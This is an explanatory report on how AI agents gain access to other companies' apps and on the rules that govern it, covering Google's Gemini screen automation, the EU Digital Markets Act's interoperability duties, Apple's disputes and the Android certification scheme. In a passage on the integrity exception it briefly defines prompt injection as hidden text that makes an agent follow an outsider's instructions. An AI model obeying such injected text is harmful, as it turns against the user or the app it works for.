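# Who controls AI agents' access to other companies' apps: platform gatekeepers, interoperability rules and app developers

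## How an AI agent reaches an app, and who can refuse it

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks of several steps for a user. Many of those tasks require other companies' apps and websites. To book a taxi, for example, the agent has to operate a taxi company's app. Users instruct an agent through a product called an AI assistant, such as Google's Gemini. In March 2026 Google began to let Gemini operate six apps, including Uber and DoorDash, on certain Android phones. By 12 November Google's unpublished list of permitted apps had 114 entries, according to Siddiqui's *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (2026), though a few of the listed apps did not work yet. Later that month Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, described using Gemini for grocery shopping, food orders and rides, and found the experience imperfect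 but futuristic.

The agents more or less work. The companies around them now argue about who decides whether a given agent may access a given app.

### The four parties

When someone tells a phone to order milk and eggs, four parties are involved. The user has an account with a grocer and pays the bill. The agent provider supplies the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The system owner controls the phone's operating system, and is Google for Android and Apple for the iPhone. The app developer, here the grocer, makes the target app, which the agent has to read or operate.

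One company can hold several of these roles. Google supplies Gemini, controls Android, and makes Gmail and Maps, which other companies would like their agents to use. It therefore decides what Gemini's competitors may do on Android. A shop with its own assistant has a smaller version of this conflict of interest, since outside agents compete with that assistant.

The user and the agent provider normally want the agent let in. The grocer has mixed interests, because an agent can bring it an order but also replace a customer's visit. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, a Google announcement to Android developers, wrote that success was shifting from getting users to open an app to getting their tasks done. That shift suits a grocer that earns its money from groceries better than one that also sells advertising. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft Research point out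 in *The Agentic Economy* that businesses that depend on advertising may resist visits by agents in place of people. Platforms may also refuse agents because of fraud, privacy and the load on their systems. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of letting agents use people's accounts, accepts all of these reasons as legitimate, but adds that a ban on every agent may also protect a platform from a new intermediary between it and its customers. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these motives is behind a refusal.

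### Four routes to the same groceries

The tidiest route is structured integration, in which the agent uses functions that the target app has chosen to expose. Usually this means an API, a documented interface through which one program calls functions of another. The grocer's programmers write a function such as "add item to basket" and describe what it needs. The agent finds the function, fills in "milk, one litre", and receives a confirmation, without anyone having to look at a screen. The function can run on the grocer's servers or on the phone itself. Android's on-device version is called AppFunctions. McCullough gives the example of Samsung's photo gallery, where a request for pictures of the user's cat triggers a function in the gallery app and the photos appear inside Gemini. Diaz (2026) reported in *Busy days?* that Google added the grocery delivery service Instacart in July 2026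 to the apps that users can connect to AI Mode, its conversational search.

This route works only if the grocer builds the function, the agent provider supports it and, on a phone, the system owner lets the agent call it. The grocer can easily refuse by not building the function, or it can limit access to partners that sign a contract. The system owner can also refuse. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that Android's on-device channels for such functions were open only to Gemini. Under that restriction, ChatGPT could not reach the grocer's app by this route even if the grocer allowed every agent.

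Screen automation does without the grocer's help. The agent reads the app's screen and simulates taps and typing. "Add milk and eggs to my grocery cart" is one of the sample requests on Google's help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, and the page sets out what happens next:

- The user permits Google's app to read and operate the screens of other apps, either always or one task at a time.
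- Gemini opens the grocery app in a virtual phone, a separate environment on the same device, and fills the basket in the background while the user does something else.
- The user can watch, stop the task or take over at any moment. For steps such as signing in, entering payment details or placing the order, Gemini may pause and hand control back.

If the grocer already has a structured connection to Gemini, Gemini uses that instead of screen automation. McCullough presented screen automation to developers as extra reach "without any developer work needed". Because the technique requires no work from developers, it also doesn't depend on their agreement.

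Whether an agent can use an app depends a great deal on the system owner. Google's servers send each phone the list of apps that Gemini may operate. In India, Siddiqui found that the list let Gemini shop at the grocery app Blinkit but not at its rival Zepto. A grocer's own ways of refusing agents are clumsier. It can try to detect and block automated tapping, forbid agents in its terms of use, close the accounts of customers who use them, or sue the agent provider. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) predicts that large platforms will go further. It argues that withholding an API stops only agents that rely on APIs, so platforms will start to design interfaces that confuse the image recognition of agents that work through the screen, without human customers noticing. This forecast is inferred from incentives, and it fits a giant platform with engineers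 to spare better than a local grocer.

A browser agent can do the same errand on the grocer's website. The browser stores cookies that keep the user logged in, so the agent's requests reach the grocer's server with the user's own credentials. Google offers a product for this too, Gemini Agent, and Android Central's *Gemini's browsing takeover is rolling out in Chrome for Android* reports that a similar function has arrived in Chrome on phones. Rivals can release their own browsers. The operating system's owner has less control here, because a browser, once installed, doesn't need a new system permission for each website. The grocer therefore has to deal with the agent provider directly, by detecting the agent, relying on its terms of use or going to court. Detection is difficult when the session is genuine and the software imitates a person clicking.

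When an agent works inside a user's account, the legal question is whether it counts as an outsider. *Delegation Rights* argues that the agent need not count as an independent app, a merchant or a recipient of data, and may instead act as the user's representative. On that view, the grocer has already given the customer access, and the agent is using it on the customer's behalf. The grocer can reply that it gave access to a person, on stated terms, and that a company whose software enters thousands of accounts is different. The technology doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about what the grocer agreed to when it opened the account.

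When an assistant works inside a messaging app, both the messaging company and the shop can refuse it. The user installs nothing new and simply writes "order milk and eggs" to the assistant. The messaging company passes the message to the agent provider through its interface for business accounts, and the agent then has to reach the grocer through an API or a browser running on the provider's own computers. The messaging company hardly needs to detect anything, because every message goes through its systems under its contract, and it can end the arrangement by changing the terms. It may also have its own assistant to promote. Rothschild and colleagues warn of "agentic walled gardens", closed systems in which the owner decides which agents may talk to each other. Their example is the free service agents that Meta launched for businesses on Facebook and Instagram in March 2025, which only users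 of Meta's platforms could reach.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires of a system owner

Much of the pressure to open phones to rival agents comes from the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA. It places fixed duties on a small number of very large companies, known as gatekeepers, so that regulators don't first have to prove an abuse of market power in each case. Under Article 3, a gatekeeper is a company that has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, runs a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and has an entrenched and durable position or will foreseeably have one soon.

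A company is presumed to meet these tests if it passes thresholds for both size and reach. It must have had yearly turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU for three years running, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. An ordinary grocery app falls far below these thresholds. A company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission, which enforces the Act, can designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation. It designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft in September 2023 and added Booking in May 2024.

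The duties apply only to particular services of a gatekeeper. Ten kinds of service can qualify, including operating systems, browsers, messaging services and virtual assistants. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Google's services, which include Android, the Chrome browser and the Play store but no virtual assistant. The duties therefore affect Gemini through Android, as a service that Google favours on a system it controls.

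The most important duty for agents is in Article 6(7), which covers interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with the functions of another's. A gatekeeper must give other providers of services and hardware free and effective interoperability with "the same hardware and software features accessed or controlled via the operating system" that its own services and hardware can use. This also covers features that it controls through a designated virtual assistant. Under the article's second sentence, the gatekeeper owes the same duty to business users and to companies offering services alongside its platform, whether or not the feature is part of the operating system.

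Article 6(7) entitles rivals only to "the same" functions that Google gives its own services. If Google lets Gemini operate other apps in the background, it must let rival agents do so equally well, but rivals can't use Article 6(7) to demand a function that Google's own services don't have. Equal access matters a lot to rivals because most people use only one phone. Scott Morton argues that an assistant with worse access to that phone will lose to the system owner's assistant even if it is the better product.

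The same paragraph lets the gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures", which it must justify, so that interoperability does not compromise the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. This exception covers only things the gatekeeper provides, not the grocer's app. It also mentions only integrity, whereas the parallel exception for messaging services, in Article 7(9), lists integrity, security and privacy. A danger such as prompt injection (text hidden in content the agent reads, which makes it follow an outsider's instructions) may hurt the user or the grocer while leaving Android itself intact, so it may not fall within the exception.

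The Commission's interpretation seems to have changed. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), a legal analysis, reports that in its earlier decision on Apple's iPhone, the Commission held that legislators had considered and rejected security and data protection as separate justifications, and that a gatekeeper could not refuse others access merely because it did not trust them. The Commission's 2026 decision on Android lets Google reserve five functions, including screen automation, for AI services that pass a certification. *Keeping the Gate* finds the two decisions contradictory and suggests that the Commission may have changed its approach because it sees agents as a different kind of risk from the connected devices in the Apple case. That seems plausible, but it leaves unclear how broad the exception would be for the next system owner.

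Article 6(7) gives no technical detail, so Article 8(2) lets the Commission adopt a specification decision, which spells out the measures that a particular gatekeeper must take. The Commission can start the procedure itself or at the gatekeeper's request. According to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, the Commission sends the gatekeeper preliminary findings within three months, publishes the proposed measures for comment, and adopts the final decision within six months of opening the case. For Android, it opened the case on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the decision, which covers 11 features, on 16 July.

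A specification decision binds the gatekeeper, which can challenge it in court. The Commission has to open a separate non-compliance case to find that the gatekeeper broke the law or to fine it. The Commission can reopen a specification if the facts change materially, if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the measures turn out not to work.

### Access to the system and access to the app

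Article 6(7) requires the system owner to open its system. It does not give ChatGPT a general right to enter a supermarket's app, let alone its website, because the supermarket is not a gatekeeper and its app is not a feature of Android. The Android decision can require Google to open Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several of its other apps to rival AI services because Google is the company under the duty.

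Other parts of the DMA grant related rights but not a right of entry. Article 6(9) requires a gatekeeper to give users, and third parties that users authorise, continuous and real-time access to the data those users generate on a designated service. An agent might use this to fetch someone's past orders from a designated marketplace, but the provision doesn't entitle it to place a new order. Article 7 requires designated messaging services to connect with other messaging services, which doesn't help an AI company that only wants its assistant to be available inside someone else's messaging app.

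Whether the grocer can still refuse agents under a parity rule depends on how they reach its app. For structured integration, the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the Android decision, limits access to tasks "that the apps and the user have chosen to make available". If the grocer builds no function for agents, neither Gemini nor its rivals can use this route, so the grocer can still refuse. For screen automation, the same document gives an example close to the one used here, in which an agent opens the user's shopping-list app in the background, reads it, then opens the supermarket's app and orders each item. It mentions the user's consent but not the supermarket's.

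App developers noticed this before the decision was final. ACT, a trade association for small app companies, complained in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) that its members have no control over which AI services their users install and no contract with those services. It also asked who is liable when an agent makes a wrong purchase inside a member's app. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, but this doesn't settle what a grocer should do when a customer wants a refund. The draft measures ACT was responding to had no certification scheme for agents. Certification tests the agent, which answers some of ACT's worries about security, but a grocer may still object to a safe agent.

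Whether equal treatment overrides that objection depends on what the system owner already allows its own agent to do. If Android gave every developer a switch that blocked all agents, including Gemini, equal treatment would not affect the switch. If there were no switch and Gemini could enter regardless, equal treatment would give every qualifying rival the same access, and the grocer would face more agents it never agreed to. A Google-built switch that blocked rivals but not Gemini would be hard to reconcile with Article 6(7). The Article does not require the grocer itself to treat agents alike, or to admit any of them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) raises the possibility of legislation against blanket blocking of automated access, because platforms might shut out outside agents to push users towards their own. Such a law would bind the target app directly.

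## Apple's iPhone under EU, British and Japanese rules

Apple makes the iPhone and controls its operating system, iOS, which includes Apple's own assistant, Siri. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan each have rules on when Apple must share the functions that Siri and its other products use. An AI company that wants its agent to work as well as Siri does on the iPhone has a legal claim to those functions in the EU and a similar claim, with wider exceptions, in Japan. In the UK, it only has a right to have Apple consider its request.

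### The two EU decisions of March 2025

On 19 March 2025 the European Commission adopted two specification decisions on Apple. One covers nine iOS features for connected devices such as smartwatches, headphones and televisions. According to the Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), only the Apple Watch could show iPhone notifications with images and reply options, only Apple's headphones could switch automatically from a computer to an incoming call, and only Apple's devices could obtain the Wi-Fi passwords saved on the phone. Apple must open these functions to other makers' devices, along with background execution (which keeps an app running while the user does something else), fast direct Wi-Fi links, close-range file transfer, media casting, the phone's short-range NFC chip and one-step pairing.

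For all nine features, Apple must provide access free of charge through complete and well-documented APIs. The features must work as well for other companies as for Apple, without extra settings or friction for the user. When Apple's own products gain a new function within one of these features, Apple must make it available to other companies too.

None of the nine features lets an assistant operate another company's app, though some are useful to AI companies. The Commission mentions AI services as one use of the fast Wi-Fi links, and a maker of AI glasses would want background execution to keep the glasses connected to its iPhone app.

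A company that needs some other function must ask Apple for it, and the other decision regulates how Apple handles these requests. *Civil Society Role Grows in EU's DMA Case Against Apple* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes Apple's original procedure as a form that Apple assessed case by case. Developers couldn't see beforehand which features they might get, and had no guarantee of an answer. Apple must now document features it has not yet opened, give timelines, let developers track their requests and report how many it approves. It also faces a heavier burden of proof when it rejects a request.

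According to the European Commission's guide to the decisions, a contact point must also answer questions within five working days, and developers can comment on Apple's proposed solution before it is final. A developer who still disagrees can ask for an internal review or use a dispute resolution mechanism. The Commission justified these measures by arguing that Apple had chosen to wait for requests instead of opening its system proactively, so the request process had to be fair for Article 6(7) to have any effect.

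### How the Commission read the integrity exception

The Commission refused to let gatekeepers choose who benefits from these duties (paragraph 75). It held that Article 6(7) sets no limits on the beneficiaries, apps, products or use cases, as long as Apple itself has or uses the feature and the third party is eligible under the DMA (paragraph 603). *Keeping the Gate*, the Wolters Kluwer analysis, quotes both passages.

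The reason, given in paragraph 66, is that choosing between third parties would require examining each one's circumstances and would bring back the case-by-case inquiry into effects on competition that legislators had rejected.

The Commission prevented the integrity exception from giving Apple the same discretion by accepting integrity as the only ground for a restriction (paragraphs 102 and 103) and ruling out mere distrust of third parties (paragraphs 112 and 113). It described trust as "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control", which nobody else can verify. In paragraph 122, it held that without verifiability a gatekeeper keeps broad discretion to abuse its power.

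Under this reading, Apple could block a headset from connecting to an iPhone if the connection would let the headset overwrite part of iOS, because the damage would be to the system and an outside engineer could confirm it. Apple could not refuse the connection merely because it doubts that the headset's maker will look after users' recordings. That doubt may well be reasonable, but it would not be Apple's role to act on it.

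The Commission stated in its press release *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) that the measures fully respect users' privacy and security. For example, other companies' devices get saved Wi-Fi passwords under the same user controls and permissions that Apple applies to its own devices. Apple can protect privacy through rules that apply equally to its own products, but it can't use privacy as a separate reason to exclude others.

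That approach suits functions that engineers can test. It is harder to apply to an agent that reads a user's messages and acts on them, because the danger depends on how the agent behaves in unfamiliar situations and how carefully its provider maintains it. Judging those things comes close to judging trustworthiness, which may be why the Commission later accepted certification for agents on Android.

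Apple (2026), responding to the draft measures for Android, argued that the Commission reads the integrity exception so narrowly that the safeguard becomes practically meaningless. It also argued that the duty in Article 6(7) covers only existing features that a gatekeeper uses for its own separate services, and only for the kinds of use that the gatekeeper itself pursues. This last limit contradicts paragraph 603. It would matter a lot for agents, because a new agent provider may want to use a phone's functions for something that Siri has never done.

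Apple also stressed that the Android measures have no legal effect on iOS, and that applying them there would be incompatible with how it designs its products. The Commission has not adopted a specification decision for AI assistants on the iPhone, so a rival assistant has to rely on Article 6(7) itself and on the request process.

### Apple's challenge in court

Apple is contesting both decisions before the EU's General Court, in cases T-354/25 and T-359/25. It objects to specific technical measures on Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing, as MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reported, but its main arguments go further. Kirkwood sets out the pleas in T-359/25, the case about the request process:

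- Article 6(7) is incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and with the principle of proportionality, so a decision that applies it is unlawful.
- Even if the article is valid, the Commission exceeded its power to specify how a gatekeeper should comply.
- The Commission misinterpreted Article 6(7) and made errors of law and fact, including in the timelines it imposed.

If Apple won on the first of these pleas, the ruling would also affect the Android decision, which rests on the same article. A win on the others might only require the Commission to redo part of its work. The Commission had already rejected Apple's intellectual property objection for lack of evidence. It reasoned that none of the measures would let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code.

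The court has let the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a non-profit that promotes free software, intervene in T-359/25. FSFE argued that annulling the decision would prevent free software developers from connecting their programs to Apple's systems and take away their right to learn which features they can request.

Apple has already argued that Article 6(7) is unlawful, in a separate case about its designation as a gatekeeper. The General Court dismissed that case on 8 July 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* reports that the judges found the argument inadmissible because the provision was neither the legal basis of the designation nor directly connected with it. The court therefore didn't decide whether Article 6(7) is lawful. Crofts (2026), in *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing*, takes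 the judgment to mean that Apple raised the point at the wrong time and would soon have another chance. That chance is its challenge to the specification decisions, which was still open on 24 July, according to FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026).

### Siri AI stays off EU iPhones

On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant. The same day it announced, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), that EU users would not get it with iOS 27 or with iPadOS 27, the iPad's system. Neowin's *Apple would rather delay Siri AI than open iOS to rival assistants* lists other functions that will be missing, including integrated AI writing tools and a Siri mode in the iPhone's camera. The Apple Watch also loses Siri AI because it depends on the iPhone. Developers based in the EU cannot test their apps with the new Siri features on these devices.

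Apple promised Siri AI to EU users of the Mac and Vision headset. The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA but not the operating systems of those two products, so Apple can offer Siri AI on them without giving rivals the same access. We can infer that Apple objects to the duty to share access rather than to running Siri AI in Europe. Its promise isn't evidence about whether sharing would be dangerous, because Apple doesn't have to share access on those products.

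Apple says it delayed Siri AI in the EU because the DMA, as the Commission interprets it, would force it to give any virtual assistant broad access to private data and control over installed apps. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that Apple had proposed a solution for the EU that would limit the data other assistants could reach and have rivals work through an Apple intermediary. Apple says the Commission accepted none of its proposals over several months.

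The Commission blames Apple. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore, replied that Apple had been unable to develop interoperability solutions that met EU standards on privacy and security. He said Apple had asked for an exemption from its duties for at least 18 months, and "that is not an option". Both accounts may be accurate, since Apple could have offered limited access and also asked for a long exemption, with each side mentioning only the part that supports its case.

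Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and Apple's Tim Cook discussed the matter by video on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Siri AI remained blocked. In mid-August, Apple and the Commission were still publicly giving different explanations, and *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) contrasted Apple's with the Commission's published Q&A.

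Article 6(7) doesn't oblige Apple to release Siri AI, and under its parity rule rivals probably can't demand a function that Siri lacks in the EU. Apple can therefore avoid the duty without openly breaking it by withholding the product. But this leaves its European customers with a worse phone than customers elsewhere, and Apple has to hope they blame the EU for that.

Markeviciute (2026) argues in Euronews that the delay has made the DMA a consumer issue, and asks what measurable benefits consumers and founders get in return. That is a fair question, but such delays can end. Apple also held back its earlier set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, from EU iPhones in 2024 but released them there in spring 2025.

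Rival assistants can do much less on an iPhone than Gemini can on some Android phones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on iOS as ordinary apps. They can answer questions, work on photos and files the user gives them, and use online services the user has connected. But iOS keeps each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading another app's data or operating its screen. So ChatGPT can't open a grocer's iPhone app and fill the basket, and has to use the grocer's website or an API on the grocer's servers instead.

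Apple may let EU users replace Siri as the default voice assistant, according to a Bloomberg report cited in heise online's *Instead of Siri*. This would make a rival assistant easier to open but wouldn't by itself let it do anything inside other apps.

### Britain's commitments

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has designated Apple and Google as having strategic market status on mobile platforms, which allows it to impose binding conduct requirements on them. For now it has accepted voluntary commitments, in effect since 1 April 2026. Both companies made promises about app review, app rankings and the use of developers' data, and Apple alone also made promises about interoperability.

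Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) sets out how developers can request interoperability through a web questionnaire. A request is eligible if it concerns system or hardware functionality equivalent to what Apple's own services or accessories use. A specialist team that has no role in developing Apple's services reviews requests in the order they arrive. Apple aims to tell the developer within four weeks whether the request is eligible and to answer later enquiries within two weeks, but it sets no deadline for deciding whether to build the feature. The commitments formally cover developers registered in the UK, although the CMA notes that Apple is running the channel worldwide.

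Apple then judges an eligible request on five criteria:

- how many users and developers are likely to use the feature
- whether it fits Apple's platform priorities for the year
- what it would cost to implement
- how it might affect user experience, performance, security, safety, privacy, integrity and accessibility
- how it might affect Apple's intellectual property.

Apple can therefore reject an AI company's proposal, even if it is sound and safe, because Apple has other priorities for the year. Those priorities are confidential, so the company can't check whether its proposal conflicts with them. Even if a request succeeds, Apple can still decide whether to build the feature, whether to offer it to the developer who asked, and whether to charge for it.

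When Apple refuses a request, it must explain how it applied the criteria. The developer can raise concerns about the process through a dedicated email address at Apple, but cannot appeal to an independent body. The CMA turned down calls for one. Apple reports confidentially to the CMA twice a year on requests, rejections, complaints and review times, and the CMA can demand further information. If Apple routinely refuses requests without good reason, the CMA will consider targeted measures, which could include binding conduct requirements.

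Most of the 53 respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed relying on commitments. Open Web Advocacy's *Apple's interoperability commitments to the UK CMA promise nothing* objects that Apple does not commit to sharing the functions its own apps and devices use, even subject to security or privacy conditions. This is correct, and the CMA doesn't really dispute it. It replied that it only aimed to have Apple consider requests fairly and in good time, not to create a default duty of interoperability. It chose commitments because they could start at once and would free its staff for other work, but acknowledged that their main drawback is that it cannot enforce them directly.

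Whether that was a good bargain depends on how Apple responds to the requests, and on how readily the CMA acts if Apple refuses most of them. The CMA is already exploring specific measures on digital wallets, connected devices and browsers, but it has so far promised only to monitor developments in AI closely.

### Japan's smartphone act

Japan imposes a statutory duty like the EU's, but lets Apple invoke security and privacy directly. The Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software took full effect on 18 December 2025. The Japan Fair Trade Commission enforces it and has designated Apple and Google. When a designated operating system controls a function, Article 7 forbids the system's owner from preventing other companies' software from using that function with the same performance as the owner's own software.

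The same article allows a restriction that is necessary for cybersecurity or to protect users' information or young people, if a less restrictive measure couldn't readily achieve the same purpose. A few other purposes, set by government order, also count. Apple can therefore rely in Japan on reasons that the Commission rejected as separate grounds in its 2025 decisions. It still needs more than a general concern, and a complete refusal should fail if a permission screen or a security test would deal with the risk.

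Apple has set up a formal process for interoperability requests in Japan, and iClarified (2026) compares the later British arrangement to it. iPhone users in Japan can also assign the side button, which normally opens Siri, to another company's voice assistant. This removes one of Siri's advantages, though the other assistant is still confined to its own sandbox.

### What Apple can refuse, and who has to prove it

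| | European Union | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer can claim | The same features Apple's own products use, free of charge | Consideration of the request, with reasons for a refusal | Use of system functions with performance equal to Apple's own software |
| What Apple may refuse | Access that would compromise the integrity of its system or features | Any request, including for reasons of cost or priorities | Access that it must restrict for security, privacy, the protection of young people or another listed purpose |
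| Who must prove what | Apple must justify a restriction as strictly necessary and proportionate | Apple explains its decision; the CMA must make the case for any binding requirement | Apple has to support its reliance on an exception |
| What can follow a refusal | Internal review, dispute resolution, enforcement by the Commission | A complaint to Apple, monitoring by the CMA | Enforcement by the Japan Fair Trade Commission |

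Suppose OpenAI asks Apple to let ChatGPT act inside other iPhone apps wherever Siri AI can. In the UK, Apple could reply that the work doesn't fit this year's priorities, and OpenAI could do little except complain. In Japan, Apple would need a reason to refuse, such as security or privacy, and would have to explain why no milder measure would work. Apple might well succeed if the agent reads private messages.

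Under the 2025 reading, Apple's only argument in the EU would be the need to protect the integrity of its own system, and Apple would have to prove that need. But Siri AI isn't on EU iPhones, so OpenAI has no Apple function to demand equal access to.

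## The EU order opening Android to rival assistants

The European Commission has spelled out what rival assistants must be able to do on Android, which it has not done for the iPhone. Its July 2026 decision (case DMA.100220) requires Google to share 11 features, nearly all of them in full by August 2027. Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

When the European Commission opened the case in January, it noted that Google had been required to comply with Article 6(7) since 7 March 2024. Nobody has ruled on whether Google breached it during those two years.

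Google added screen automation to Gemini while the case was running, and the next month the Commission published draft measures that would make Google share it with rival assistants. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, records that outsiders had until 13 May to comment. The Commission adopted the final decision eleven days before the six-month limit. On the same day it adopted a separate decision on sharing Google's search data with rival search engines, and news reports often treat the two as one order.

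### What Gemini could do that installed rivals could not

Android has plenty of rival assistants. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, point out in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. They add that phone manufacturers can give an AI company deeper access after vetting it. The Commission objects to the gap in access between Gemini and the assistants that users install themselves.

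According to the European Commission, voice activation, actions in other apps and an understanding of the user's context were almost exclusively available to Gemini on Android. For example, on a supported phone, someone can say "Hey Google" with the screen off and have Gemini open a food delivery app in the background, find their usual dish from a Thai restaurant and fill in the address. Someone who prefers ChatGPT has to pick up the phone, and even then ChatGPT can't operate the delivery app.

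*Keeping the Gate*, the Wolters Kluwer analysis, describes a loop of four stages that any assistant has to complete. The user must be able to reach the assistant (invocation), which then needs information about the user's situation (context), the means to act (actions) and enough computing power to do all this quickly (resources). Google controls both Android and a competing assistant, so a gap at any stage could make fair competition unrealistic. The Commission grouped the 11 features by these four stages. An earlier Wolters Kluwer commentary on the draft described covering all four stages as an advantage, because this makes it harder for Google to comply at one stage while blocking rivals at another.

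### The 11 features

Two features concern invocation, or how the user starts an assistant. Holding down the home button, or the navigation handle that replaces it on many phones, opens Google's Circle to Search, which looks up whatever is on the screen. The order bars Google from reserving this gesture for its own services. A traveller with a Greek menu on the screen could hold the button and have another company's assistant translate it.

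The other invocation feature is the wake word. A phone can't run a large AI model all day to listen for its user, so a low-power chip compares sound from the microphone with a small stored model of the wake phrase and starts the assistant when they match. Google must let other companies store their own sound models, and detection must work with the display off and in battery-saving mode. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of summoning ChatGPT by voice as the preferred assistant. Later, several assistants must be able to listen at once, so that a user can call one for music and another for work. Apple objected to the draft partly because voice activation can capture audio by accident or without permission. Each extra wake word presumably adds to this risk, which "Hey Google" also carries.

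Three features give an assistant context:

- **Centralised access to apps' data.** Google's services can search data that apps have stored on the phone through one system, AppSearch, instead of going through each app in turn. Rivals will get the same kind of access to data that the app and the user have chosen to share with other assistants. This is faster than a cloud search and works without an internet connection.
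- **Context-aware intelligence.** Google's Magic Cue can offer help before the user asks for it. If a partner sends a message asking about a flight, for example, the flight number from an email can appear next to the conversation. To offer something similar, a rival needs the inputs (such as the screen's contents or the phone's location), the processing power to interpret them, and a place on the screen to show the result. The decision covers all of these.
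- **Ambient data.** This is the live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. An assistant could use it to recognise an object in front of the camera or to guide someone through an unfamiliar menu.

Three more features let the assistant act. Structured on-device integration lets rivals use Android's AppFunctions. Google must also make functions of eight of its own apps available to them: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. An assistant that can't add a meeting to Google Calendar isn't much use to someone who keeps their schedule there. Screen automation runs through an Android mechanism called Computer Control, which Google had reserved for its own services. System integration lets the assistant change the phone's settings, for example to turn off Bluetooth or dim the display.

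The last three features provide resources. Android comes with AI models, including Gemini Nano, that can summarise text, proofread or recognise speech on the phone without sending anything to a server. Rivals must be able to use these models with the same performance as Google's services. They must also be able to install their own models on equal terms and share them with other apps, so that several apps could use one speech model instead of each installing its own copy. Background execution lets an assistant finish a task after the user has switched to another app or put the phone away.

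*Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called rivals' access to Android's on-device models free-riding on Google's innovation. That charge is weakened by the Commission's decision to limit the duty to models that are part of Android, already on the phone and already accessible to outside developers. The decision guarantees equal terms for something Google had chosen to offer, although Google can no longer keep the best performance for itself.

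### Equal terms, and by when

Google could technically provide all 11 features and still make them useless, for example by hiding a permission deep in the settings or supporting only its own Pixel phones. Several general duties are meant to prevent this. Google must:

- provide access free of charge on all Android devices, including those of other manufacturers
- make that access as effective as its own, without needlessly cumbersome settings or extra steps for the user
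- provide it whether or not the assistant holds a default role on the phone
- supply complete documentation and technical help, and let developers test the features before release
- share any new function of the 11 features as soon as its own services get it.

The rule on default roles matters because it affects whether people switch assistants. If only the default assistant had the best functions, people who had never changed their settings could install a rival but couldn't find out what it could do. It would look worse than Gemini, and they would have little reason to switch.

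Manufacturers can still customise Android as long as they don't impede interoperability. They don't have to add hardware, so the wake-word duty applies only to phones that already have the necessary chip. Google can't pass the implementation work on to manufacturers. They can also still choose which apps to preinstall and set as defaults, and charge for those placements. A small AI company may therefore get the same functions as Gemini but lose the most prominent place on the phone to a company that paid for it.

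The duty to share new functions applies only within the 11 features. If Google develops a function outside them, Article 6(7) still applies, but no specification sets out how Google must comply. Disputes are likely over whether a new Gemini ability extends one of the 11 features or falls outside them.

Google must implement the measures in the next major version, Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. By that date, Gemini will have had screen automation for about 17 months. Google has until Android 19, and 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

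### How an assistant gets certified

Google may require certification for five of the features: screen automation, structured on-device integration, system integration, centralised access to apps' data, and context-aware intelligence. The other six, including ambient data, need no certification. An uncertified assistant could respond to its wake word and, with the user's consent, watch the screen, but it could not use the restricted features to tap anything in another app. *Keeping the Gate* notes that the restricted features are almost exactly those with the greatest competitive value.

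The scheme works as follows:

1. Google writes the conditions. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment, and final terms by 1 May 2027. The conditions may cover privacy, security and integrity, but Google can't add commercial requirements.
2. From 1 May 2027, agent providers can apply. Either Google or an independent certifier, which the measures call a trusted certification authority, assesses the application.
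3. The assessor checks the assistant and the company behind it against the conditions, and must finish within four weeks of receiving the application.
4. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant" and can use the restricted features. Services that aren't AI assistants have a separate procedure.
5. Google can later suspend an assistant temporarily or revoke its certificate. The provider can appeal to a body that Google appoints.

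A company that applied on the first day should have its answer by the end of May 2027, two months before Google's deadline for the features. That leaves a little time to fix a problem and apply again.

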